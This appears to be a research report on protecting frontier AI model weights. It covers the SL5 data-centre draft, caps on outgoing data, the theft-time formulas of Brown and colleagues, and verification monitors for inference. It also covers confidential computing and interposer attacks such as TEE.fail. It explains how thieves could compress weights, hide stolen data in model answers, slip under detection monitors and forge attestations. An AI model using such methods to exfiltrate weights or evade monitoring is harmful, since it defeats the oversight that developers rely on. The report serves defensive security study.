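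Raising the cap would not solve the problem. The cap exists to stop anything as large as the weights from leaving, and uncompressed gradients are that large. Any limit high enough for the sites to exchange gradients every minute would also let a thief remove the entire model in a minute.

That leaves physical media, and two terabytes fit on one drive. If each exchange took six hours to copy the data, check the drive, escort it to the other site and load it there, with couriers travelling in both directions at once, doing this after each of the 100,000 steps would take about 68 years.

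The two sites would therefore have to exchange data far less often. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative possibility, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can carry out alone. In the example, daily exchanges would mean 69 courier trips instead of 100,000, but each site would take 1,440 steps between trips and the two copies of the model would drift apart. Combining them might waste some of the work or produce a worse model. The draft concludes that training across several sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule, or may need methods very different from today's.

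The rule is much easier to follow for a company that only wants to run a finished model in several places. Each new version takes one courier trip per site, and after that the enclaves don't need to communicate. The rule therefore mainly burdens companies whose largest training runs don't fit in one facility. They could build a bigger site, train a smaller model or accept less security during training. Competition will push them towards accepting less security unless their rivals face the same rule.

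Thiergart and colleagues present the ban on direct links as open to revision. They don't know whether a long-distance connection can be secured against the most capable states, even with several approved encryption devices in a row, and they invite evidence either way. If such links proved secure, two sites might operate as one large enclave. But a link fast enough for training would also let anyone who broke into it copy the weights out quickly.

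### A simpler building for finished models

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that developers could build today with proven technologies. The two judgements are compatible because the newer design does much less. It only runs models that have already been trained, on fixed software, with limited connections and very restricted physical access. Data passes through diodes, devices that physically allow traffic in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as specified.

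Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, argue for a special-purpose building of this kind, with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. They conclude that starting with a general-purpose data centre and adding controls has "limited upside". One reason is that nobody has to defend a feature the facility doesn't have. A facility that always runs the same program can reject everything else, but if researchers change the code every day, its operators have to decide each time whether the new code is safe.

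This reasoning is persuasive for running models, but it barely applies to training, which depends on frequent changes to the code. RAND acknowledges that the constraints limit the design's general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also urges builders to begin detailed design and prototypes, so "today" means that the necessary technologies exist, not that anyone has assembled and tested the whole facility. The design would protect a developer's model only after training. Until then, the weights would be in the larger, busier facility where the model is trained.

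### Familiar controls in an unfamiliar place

Much of the SL5 building would be familiar to people who handle US classified material. The directive on secure rooms took effect in 2010, and the TEMPEST document that the draft cites dates from 1992. Mantraps, protected cables, intrusion alarms and the two-person rule are also established practice. Governments have therefore shown that organisations can build and run such facilities. It is less clear how well they stop the best attackers, since one of RAND's experts reported that even classified networks sometimes connect to the outside by accident.

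As far as the public record shows, applying these rules to a frontier data centre is new. The secure-room rules protect documents and conversations as well as computers, while an AI data centre must bring in huge amounts of power and remove the resulting heat through the same shielded barrier. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, existing data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against signal leaks. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres.

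Thiergart and colleagues expect that SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705, with extra rules for AI sites. One of them, Luis Cosio, was due to present such an addition, called AI705, at the NIST workshop in July 2026. The weight enclaves depart further from current practice than the building does. No frontier laboratory is publicly known to train its models on machines that run only signed code and sit behind a physical cap on outgoing data.

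The draft also lists unresolved questions, several of which affect construction. One is how strong the shielding on the racks must be, and the final requirement may be less than the full NSA specification. Another is whether a weight enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. A company could probably fit separate racks into an existing hall, but a separate building has to be in the plans from the beginning. The draft also leaves open how far red zones must have their own power, cooling and fire-suppression systems. If two zones share a cooling plant, an attacker who reaches the plant could shut down both.

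The paired encryption devices make the link between sites less reliable. They are meant to fail closed, so if either device breaks, the link stops working rather than sending traffic with less protection. This happens more often with two devices than with one, and the draft does not yet specify how to provide spares without giving attackers another way in. The devices must also meet NIST's demanding federal standard for encryption modules, but the government and its contractors can use a stronger class of device certified by the NSA. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the NIST standard is good enough against the attackers they have in mind. If it isn't, a private company would need government help to link its sites.

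Finally, someone has to decide whether a finished building meets the rules. The draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, but raises the question of whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The doubt is justified, because a gap in the shielding or a badly sealed duct is invisible in normal use, and the person who has to report it works for the company that would pay for the repairs and lose computing time during them.

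## Can limits on outgoing data keep the weights inside?

A cap on outgoing data depends on far fewer details being right than many other controls in a secure data centre, which can depend on thousands. If the only line out of a data centre can carry 100 gigabytes a day, a thief using that line needs at least ten days to remove a one-terabyte weight file. This is true even if the thief controls the server that holds the weights, as long as the thief doesn't also control the device that enforces the cap.

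The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt developed the idea in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most secrets, such as emails and source code, are so small that no practical limit on traffic could keep them in. Model weights are much larger than these secrets and the text a model writes, so a laboratory might be able to set a cap that is too low for the weights but high enough for its normal work.

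### Why a model's output might stay small

The proposal depends on how much text a model sends out over its lifetime compared with its size. Greenblatt used an economic argument to estimate this ratio. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its weights. A company that expected the model to generate vastly more text than it trained on would usually do better to spend more on training a better model. Lifetime output should therefore be at most ten or a hundred times the amount of training text, which puts it within a few orders of magnitude of the size of the weights. The argument is weaker for cheap models, which companies keep small so that they can run them in huge volumes.

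Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens. If the laboratory could compress each token to a tenth of a bit, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At one bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. In a small experiment, Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but reaching a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures.

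Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that the proposal would cheaply ensure that nobody could take the weights without defeating the building's physical security. He put the chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60 per cent.

### From a proposal to a hardware cap

In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing data, along with its model Claude Opus 4. If unusual traffic suggests that someone is copying the weights, security systems can block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the cap, so outsiders can't calculate how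 much it would slow a theft. Anthropic lists the controls among its measures against non-state attackers, a more modest aim than stopping a leading intelligence agency.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times, OpenAI instead keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access. This reduces the number of ways data can leave but doesn't limit how much can leave through an approved connection.

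In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues rely on the hardware cap on data leaving each weight enclave. An intruder who takes over a server can change its software settings but can't make a physically slow link faster. The cap is meant to work even if nobody notices the attempted theft. Each laboratory sets its own cap, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and regularly tests whether data can get out.

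The draft suggests several ways to stay under a low cap. A laboratory can remove a model's reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or combine many results into one. It can also let the protected model send out only the plan for an experiment, which a weaker model runs outside the enclave. All of this assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If they aren't, Thiergart and colleagues say the laboratory needs other controls.

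### The traffic that customers need

The assumption may well be false for a company with many customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post accompanying a 2026 research paper, estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap high enough to allow that much text would therefore let the weights out in about a day.

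This rough estimate starts from traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and assumes that OpenAI produces about four times as much. One reader used other companies' published figures to estimate that the weights and each data centre's daily text output were both 1 to 10 terabytes. The post's author largely agreed. A one-terabyte model that produced a terabyte of text every day for six months would send out about 180 times its own size. That is within the range Greenblatt expected, but a cap that allowed so much output could not protect the weights on its own.

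Taking the weights in one day is the worst case, because the thief would have to fill the whole line with stolen data. Another reader pointed out that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. However, a cap must leave room for busy periods. If a company sets the cap at twice its average traffic, a thief could use the spare half to take the weights in a day while every customer still got an answer.

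Monitoring could catch that too, because the extra data would not match any customer's request. A careful thief would therefore hide the stolen data inside ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. This is much slower, because most of each answer must still read like a normal reply.

### How long a hidden theft takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, propose a simple model of such a theft. The thief has already broken into a server that answers the public and can read the weights, but can't enter the building. The data leaves in answers to accounts that the thief controls. The number of days needed is the number of bits to move divided by the number of hidden bits that leave each day:

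T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry stolen data. The paper describes c as the reduction in size, but the formula multiplies by c and uses a value of 1/32, so c must be the fraction that remains.

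If the theft takes T days and the company has a chance p of noticing it on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T, because the theft has to go unnoticed every day.

Brown and colleagues based their figures on a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. They assume the thief has up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of each answer. The table shows the formula's results at those upper limits for different kinds of output.

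| What an average user receives each day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the output is text alone and the chance of detection is the paper's assumed 0.1 per cent a day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. The type of output can matter even more than compression, since adding one image a day speeds up the theft about fiftyfold. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest physically separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that send finished images, sound and video to users. Only the language model's own output would then have to leave the protected servers.

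The formula is better for comparing defences than for predicting a real theft. Nobody has measured the daily chance of detection, and it is constant in the model however fast the thief works. In practice, 200,000 accounts would be easier to spot than 200, so a thief would have to accept more risk to work faster. The model also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the hacked servers, which a defender might notice.

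### How far weights can shrink

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed models have to work quickly and well straight away. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage later with more training. To find out how much smaller this makes a stolen file, Brown and colleagues compressed two open models that started at 16 bits per weight, retrained them, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

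| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion weights) | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. When an established method compressed the same model to that size, the model scored no better than chance. A model with random weights also scored no better than chance after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

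The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. It was also retrained on 50 million tokens instead of one billion, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and retraining.

The paper's largest figure, a possible 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Brown and colleagues didn't run full evaluations of the compressed model, so whether it would still be useful is unknown. The benchmark evidence for compression above tenfold with little loss therefore comes from a single model, roughly a thousandth the size of the frontier model in their example. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage to performance on the long, difficult tasks that make a frontier model worth stealing. Even so, a defender can't safely assume that a thief would have to move the full file.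 The weight comparisons suggest that larger models may be easier to compress.

These ratios depend on the starting precision. If a company already stores its model at 8 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits is only a 7-fold reduction, because the original is half the size of a 16-bit model while the compressed file is the same size.

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. The first, retraining a model to make it harder to compress, raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. The researchers easily undid the rearrangement for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

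The third defence, a hidden watermark, can't prevent theft but could identify a stolen copy and the server it came from. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived ordinary further training. The researchers didn't test it against a thief who tries to remove it.

### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A company can also reduce the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by running some answers again on a computer the thief doesn't control.

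Language models choose each token partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number called a seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, a second computer should produce almost the same answer. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server checks a random sample of the answers and flags tokens it would have been unlikely to choose. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier already has the full text and can check every position at once.

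The match isn't perfect, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and on how many requests they process together. These small differences can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In the paper's experiments, only about 2 per cent of tokens could vary in this way, so a thief could hide very little data in them.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with up to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of what the output could theoretically carry, which would slow a thief down more than 200-fold. In their example of a one-terabyte model with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, theft would take over 200 days instead of one. "Gb" usually means gigabits, but the one-day figure works only if they meant gigabytes.

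The paper also gives two different false-positive rates. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01 per cent. If the rate applies to individual tokens, a million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. The lower figure is probably the intended one.

The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who could fill the whole output with stolen data. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could use at most about a tenth of ordinary text, so the slowdown relative to that thief would be tens of times. On the other hand, a real thief would probably struggle to reach the upper limit of 0.5 per cent.

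That limit also holds only if the logs are tamper-proof, the thief cannot predict which answers the company will check, and no data leaks by other routes, such as the timing of messages. The verification server must stay secure too, and because it needs its own copy of the model, it is another place from which to steal the weights. The thief may also choose prompts that create more variation than ordinary conversations do, and the paper leaves open how much this would help.

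### What compression does to the 200 days

The two papers' results can be combined, though neither paper does so. Suppose a model has 500 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, which makes a one-terabyte file. The company sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, and verification limits hidden data to 0.5 per cent of that, or 5 gigabytes a day. Stealing the full file would take 200 days. If the thief first compressed it 16-fold, to one bit per weight, the theft would take 12.5 days.

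If the company has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 13 per cent to 88 per cent. To bring it back to 13 per cent, the company would have to raise its daily chance of detection to about 15 per cent. If the one-terabyte file were instead stored at 8 bits per weight, compressing it to one bit per weight would shrink it only 8-fold. The theft would then take 25 days and succeed about 78 per cent of the time.

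### Adding up weak evidence

The chance of detection is therefore as important as the cap. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tries to improve detection by combining evidence from many answers. A thief who leaks the weights slowly may leave very little evidence in any single token, and an alarm that checks billions of tokens one by one will eventually go off by chance, even if they carry no stolen data.

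The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer contains a mismatch too large to be a likely rounding error and falls when it doesn't, and an alarm sounds if it reaches 200. The chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below 1 per cent, however long the test runs. This guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the sample used to set up the test, so a change in the model, the serving software or the mix of prompts may require a new sample.

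The researchers first simulated a thief who doesn't know the seed. On each of four open models, the test caught the thief in all 1,000 simulated streams of answers, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and no honest stream set it off. They then set the earlier per-token method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That method missed every attack and raised false alarms on every honest stream. This was a harsh comparison, because the 2025 paper had let each company decide how to combine the evidence from different tokens.

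A thief who knows the seed can make the changes look more like rounding errors. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested leaks of 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token against this kind of monitoring, over 250 answers. On Qwen3-32B, the monitoring detected every leak at 0.026 bits per token or more, but only about 6 per cent at 0.010. On Llama-3.2-3B, it detected none at the lowest rate, 46 per cent at the middle rate and all at the highest. It detected almost nothing on OLMoE-1B-7B and nothing on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold result. Answers without hidden data from these two models already contain more mismatches, so the thief's changes stand out less.

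Even the leaks that went undetected were slow, at most 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B. If a company sends out 500 billion tokens a day (one terabyte at two bytes per token) and the thief can use every answer, about 1.9 gigabytes would leak each day. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take roughly 530 days, or 33 days after 16-fold compression. A real monitor would also keep running after 250 answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would eventually catch the thief.

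### Compressing the text instead

A company can also compress its outgoing text, which lets it set a lower cap. Greenblatt suggested placing a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the cap. Words that the weaker model predicts take almost no data to send, so most of the traffic is the less predictable parts of each answer.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how much several versions of this idea could achieve. The accompanying blog post uses the results to calculate the minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model from a company that sends out one terabyte of text a day.

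| Method | Compressed size of the text | Minimum time for a theft |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
| Exact text, general model | 18% | 5 days |
| Exact text, models adapted to each topic | 9% | 10 days |
| Answers rewritten to be shorter | 3–4% | 20 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days, if it worked reliably |

The last method resembles the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a small model outside the cap, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Claude Opus, a stronger model inside, replies with ten bits, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions use no outgoing bandwidth because Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce them.

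This fixed 23 to 72 per cent of Haiku's answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones, counting only problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not. However, much of the improvement came from the extra thinking rather than from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it fixed 19 per cent of these problems on a test of school mathematics, compared with 23 per cent with Opus's help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 per cent. Opus could also see the correct answers while replying, which would not be possible in normal use. According to the post, the method isn't ready for production, so the 250 days are still hypothetical.

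Exact compression is closer to practical use, because customers still receive the same text. Its main technical problem, which also arises in verification, is that the models compressing and decompressing the text must calculate identical probabilities. One small rounding difference can garble the rest of a message.

A tenfold gain from compressing text would help, but 16-fold compression of the weights would more than cancel it, cutting the ten days to about 15 hours. The company can measure how well its own text compresses but can only guess how well a thief could compress the weights.

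A lower cap also does little against a thief who hides data in answers. In the earlier example, the hidden 5 gigabytes a day would fit under a cap of 100 gigabytes. Verification limits this kind of theft, but the cap is still needed to limit a thief who is willing to be noticed and tries to finish before anyone can react. A company that serves the public therefore needs both, along with a security team that can cut the connection within hours.

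### Thefts that fit under any cap

Limits on outgoing data protect weights only because weights are large. An encryption key is often 256 bits long. At the highest leak rate that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a key that size would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 13 pages of text. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would then need nothing else from the data centre. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not prevent the theft of small secrets. Many algorithmic insights are also small enough to leak this way.

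Some valuable parts of a model are small as well. Companies can customise a model with an adapter, a file of extra weights that may take up only 100 megabytes. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates that an organisation sending out one gigabyte a day could lose such a file in 2.4 hours.

A cap also can't stop an intruder from running the model on the company's own machines without the usual monitoring. Greenblatt considered this less serious than losing the weights but still a potentially huge problem. A cap doesn't prevent distillation from the model's ordinary answers either.

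Finally, a cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Greenblatt proposes a data centre with one entrance, where everyone is searched on leaving and maintenance staff work in groups that watch each other. Forcing thieves to use physical methods would still be a major gain, because it would rule out anyone who can only attack remotely. But under the SL5 draft, couriers will have legitimate reasons to carry complete copies of the weights out of the building on encrypted drives, and a lower cap gives a thief more to gain by recruiting one of them.

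## Can chips protect weights from someone who controls the machine?

A thief who stole the encrypted drives that couriers would carry between SL5 sites could not read the weights without the key. A developer can encrypt weights on disk and on the network, but a processor needs the decrypted numbers to do its calculations. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the weights while they are decrypted, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines.

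Some cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) judged them too slow for many practical uses. Confidential computing is faster because the processor works on unencrypted weights. It is designed to keep everyone on the machine from reading them.

### From a key in the chip to an encrypted answer

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, introduced confidential computing with its Hopper chips and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's own white paper, describe the main parts. A developer can use them to protect a weight file as follows:

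1. Each accelerator has an identity key fused into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware (its built-in control software) and refuses to run any other.
2. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, sets up a confidential virtual machine. The host's operating system and hypervisor can't read this machine's memory. Nvidia's driver runs inside it and agrees on a session key with the accelerator.
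3. Both chips produce attestations, signed statements of their identity and of the code they are running. The developer checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates.
4. The developer keeps the key to the weights on a separate system, which releases it only if the attestations match approved hardware and code.
5. The weights travel to the accelerator through a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the rest of the machine can read but that holds only encrypted data. Each message carries a tag that exposes tampering and depends on a running count, so the accelerator rejects an old message that an attacker sends again.
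6. The accelerator decrypts the weights into a region of its own memory that the host can't read. It calculates the answer, encrypts it and sends it back through the buffer.

Blackwell also encrypts the links between up to eight accelerators in a server. In an eight-accelerator mode for Hopper, Nvidia removed this encryption to improve performance. Both generations lock the debugging port and turn off performance counters, whose readings could reveal what the chip is doing.

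Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the accelerator's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that it does, at a time when no cloud provider offered the chip in this mode for testing. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *CloakLM* (2026) report that the chip controls who can read the memory but stores the weights there unencrypted. *CloakLM* explains that the chip reads the weights constantly, so decrypting them every time would slow it down too much. The later account is probably right, because it agrees with a detailed study of Nvidia's design. If so, an attacker who could physically tap the memory could read the weights, but this memory is much harder to reach than a plug-in module because it sits in the same package as the processor.

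Attestation also shows only which code is running, not whether that code is safe, and better hardware would not change this. If the approved program that answers customers has a flaw, an intruder who exploits it is inside the protected environment and can read whatever the program can read. Confidential computing is therefore most useful against a cloud provider's administrators or a hacked operating system, and much less useful against an employee who can get a malicious program approved.

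### What SL5 would require of an accelerator

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker completely controls the server around it. Blackwell meets part of this aim.

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| The accelerator itself blocks the host from its memory, and the host can't override this | Blocks the host, but relies on the main processor's protected environment |
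| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, for up to eight in one server |
| Only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Yes |
| Only signed code, including each small program that makes up a calculation | Relies on the main processor's protected environment |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the computing cores and memory | Nvidia doesn't claim protection against sophisticated physical attacks |

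The reliance on the main processor matters most, because a developer that trusts an Nvidia accelerator must also trust an Intel or AMD chip, its firmware and the software inside the confidential virtual machine. Under the draft, accelerators would prove their identity to each other without going through the host, and attestation would be continuous, with logs that reveal tampering.

The links between accelerators raise a similar problem. Yin and Wang found that separate customers could each use a protected group of accelerators in one server. But the host still runs the software that sets up the switches between the chips, and attestation doesn't cover that software or its routing settings, so a customer can check the chips at both ends of a link but not how the host has configured the switches.

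Outsiders also struggle to check the design as a whole. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to piece together a description of Nvidia's system, which they call proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. A laboratory that needs protection from the most capable states would have to trust much of this system without checking it, or negotiate access to the design.

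### Approved programs in the wrong order

Signing every program is not enough if an attacker can choose the order they run in. The main processor directs an accelerator by sending it many small programs, called kernels, which do tasks such as multiplying tables of numbers or copying blocks of memory. In a simplified simulation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a single step of text generation took about 181 kernel launches.

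An attacker who controls the host could leak the weights using only genuine, approved programs. The attacker could point a program meant to copy the model's answer at the weights instead, then use another program to send the copy out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They report that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it, and discuss two possible remedies.

Ascend-CC, a research design by Dhar and colleagues, doesn't rely on the host's main processor for security. The model's owner encrypts the weights and programs and specifies the order in which the programs must run. When the host starts a run, the accelerator first cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the model and the input. It then checks that the programs are genuine and in the right order before decrypting the weights. When the run ends, it encrypts the answer and restores the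 host's access only to the memory that holds it. It also blocks copying from any memory that held the model or the input, so a dishonest host can't pass off the model's location as the location of the answer.

Dhar and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, built the design by changing the software and firmware of an existing Huawei chip, the Ascend 910A. The design generally slowed models of 7 to 13 billion weights by less than 0.1 per cent. It slowed a tiny model by up to 16 per cent on very short inputs, because encryption takes up a larger share of the time when a calculation is quick.

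These results are encouraging but far from showing that the design would work in a frontier data centre. The chip has 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 70-billion-weight model, and a frontier model needs many accelerators that exchange data constantly. The researchers gave only an informal argument that the design is secure, and it doesn't cover side channels. A laboratory also couldn't install such a system on its own, because the accelerator accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed.

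The other remedy is to combine many small programs into a few large ones, called fused kernels, so an attacker has fewer pieces to rearrange. The laboratory would have to verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in any combination. This remedy doesn't require the manufacturer's help, but it makes the software harder to write. It should suit a finished model that always runs the same code, but in research every change to a fused kernel would need a new check. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether both remedies are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability work.

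### Physical attacks on protected processors

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats Nvidia defends against, but list protection against basic ones as a goal. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer, a small device inserted between two components to read or change the data passing between them. Thiergart and colleagues' statement that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks is therefore slightly too strong for Nvidia. However, Nvidia leaves the protection of the main processor's memory to Intel and AMD, and in autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks that used interposers to defeat that protection. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's protected environments, and SEV is AMD's.

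| Attack | Researchers | What they broke | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | SGX and SEV, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | SGX attestation, on servers with DDR4 memory | Second-hand electronics |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik, LLC | SGX, TDX and the latest version of SEV, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |

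KU Leuven reported that its researchers extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers obtained an SGX attestation key from a machine that still had fully trusted status. SC Media reported that this took less than 45 minutes.

TEE.fail matters most for AI because it affects the processors that Nvidia's system relies on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to memory encryption that always turns the same data into the same scrambled form, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key. Intel used a stronger method in earlier consumer chips, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, so Intel switched to one that could protect up to a terabyte. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, which made the attack easier to dismiss.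 The TEE.fail equipment costs under $1,000, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, although such an attacker would probably lack the necessary skill and access to a server.

A stolen Intel attestation key let Chuang and colleagues sign false attestations for any machine. They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing without breaking into the accelerator, even though their AI software was running with no protection.

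A thief could exploit this without touching a laboratory's servers by buying a suitable server, extracting its attestation key in private and using that key to make an unprotected machine look protected. If the laboratory's key service accepts any machine with a valid attestation, it could send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the service.

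A laboratory can block this route by keeping a list of processors it knows are in its own buildings and accepting only those. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists, or checks on a machine's location, and several blockchain projects are already adopting them. The lists are harder to rely on when another organisation hosts the model, because that organisation then has physical possession of the approved processors.

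Even with such a list, someone could tamper with an approved server inside the data centre. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the core of the server's operating system. An insider with a few minutes at an open server could therefore work with a remote hacker to carry out an attack that neither could carry out alone. Locked server rooms, searches and the two-person rule are still necessary, because confidential computing reduces the trust a laboratory must place in administrators but not in people who can open the machines.

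The manufacturers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Owners of these processors therefore have to rely on physical security for as long as they use them.

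### What the protection costs

Two groups measured how much confidential computing slows Blackwell accelerators. Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight B200 chips, and Yin and Wang used one with eight of the newer B300s.

| Work | Chip | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices, the core calculation | B300 | 0.2% |
| Running a model, well-configured software | B200 | About 1–3% |
| Running a model, standard software settings | B200 | 30–40% |
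| Running a model, various settings | B300 | 13–27% |
| Training on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% |

Protection barely slows the calculations themselves. Most of the slowdown when running a model comes from traffic between the main processor and the accelerator, because each instruction or transfer passes through the encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds for every kernel launch on a single chip. In their simulation, protection made each step of text generation take 2.4 times as long when the launches were sent one by one, but only 4 per cent longer when the whole step was sent as one package.

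Software changes can recover much of the speed lost when a model is protected. In one test, Yin and Wang regained 57 per cent of it by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a large model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Nvidia reports that protected models run at up to 98 per cent of normal speed, which agrees with the best results on the B200.

Both groups have an interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala, whose dstack software was among the systems that the TEE.fail researchers fooled. But their papers also report large losses, and each compares the same hardware with protection on and off. Yin and Wang caution that their main figures come from single test runs, so those figures are better evidence of large effects than of differences of a few per cent.

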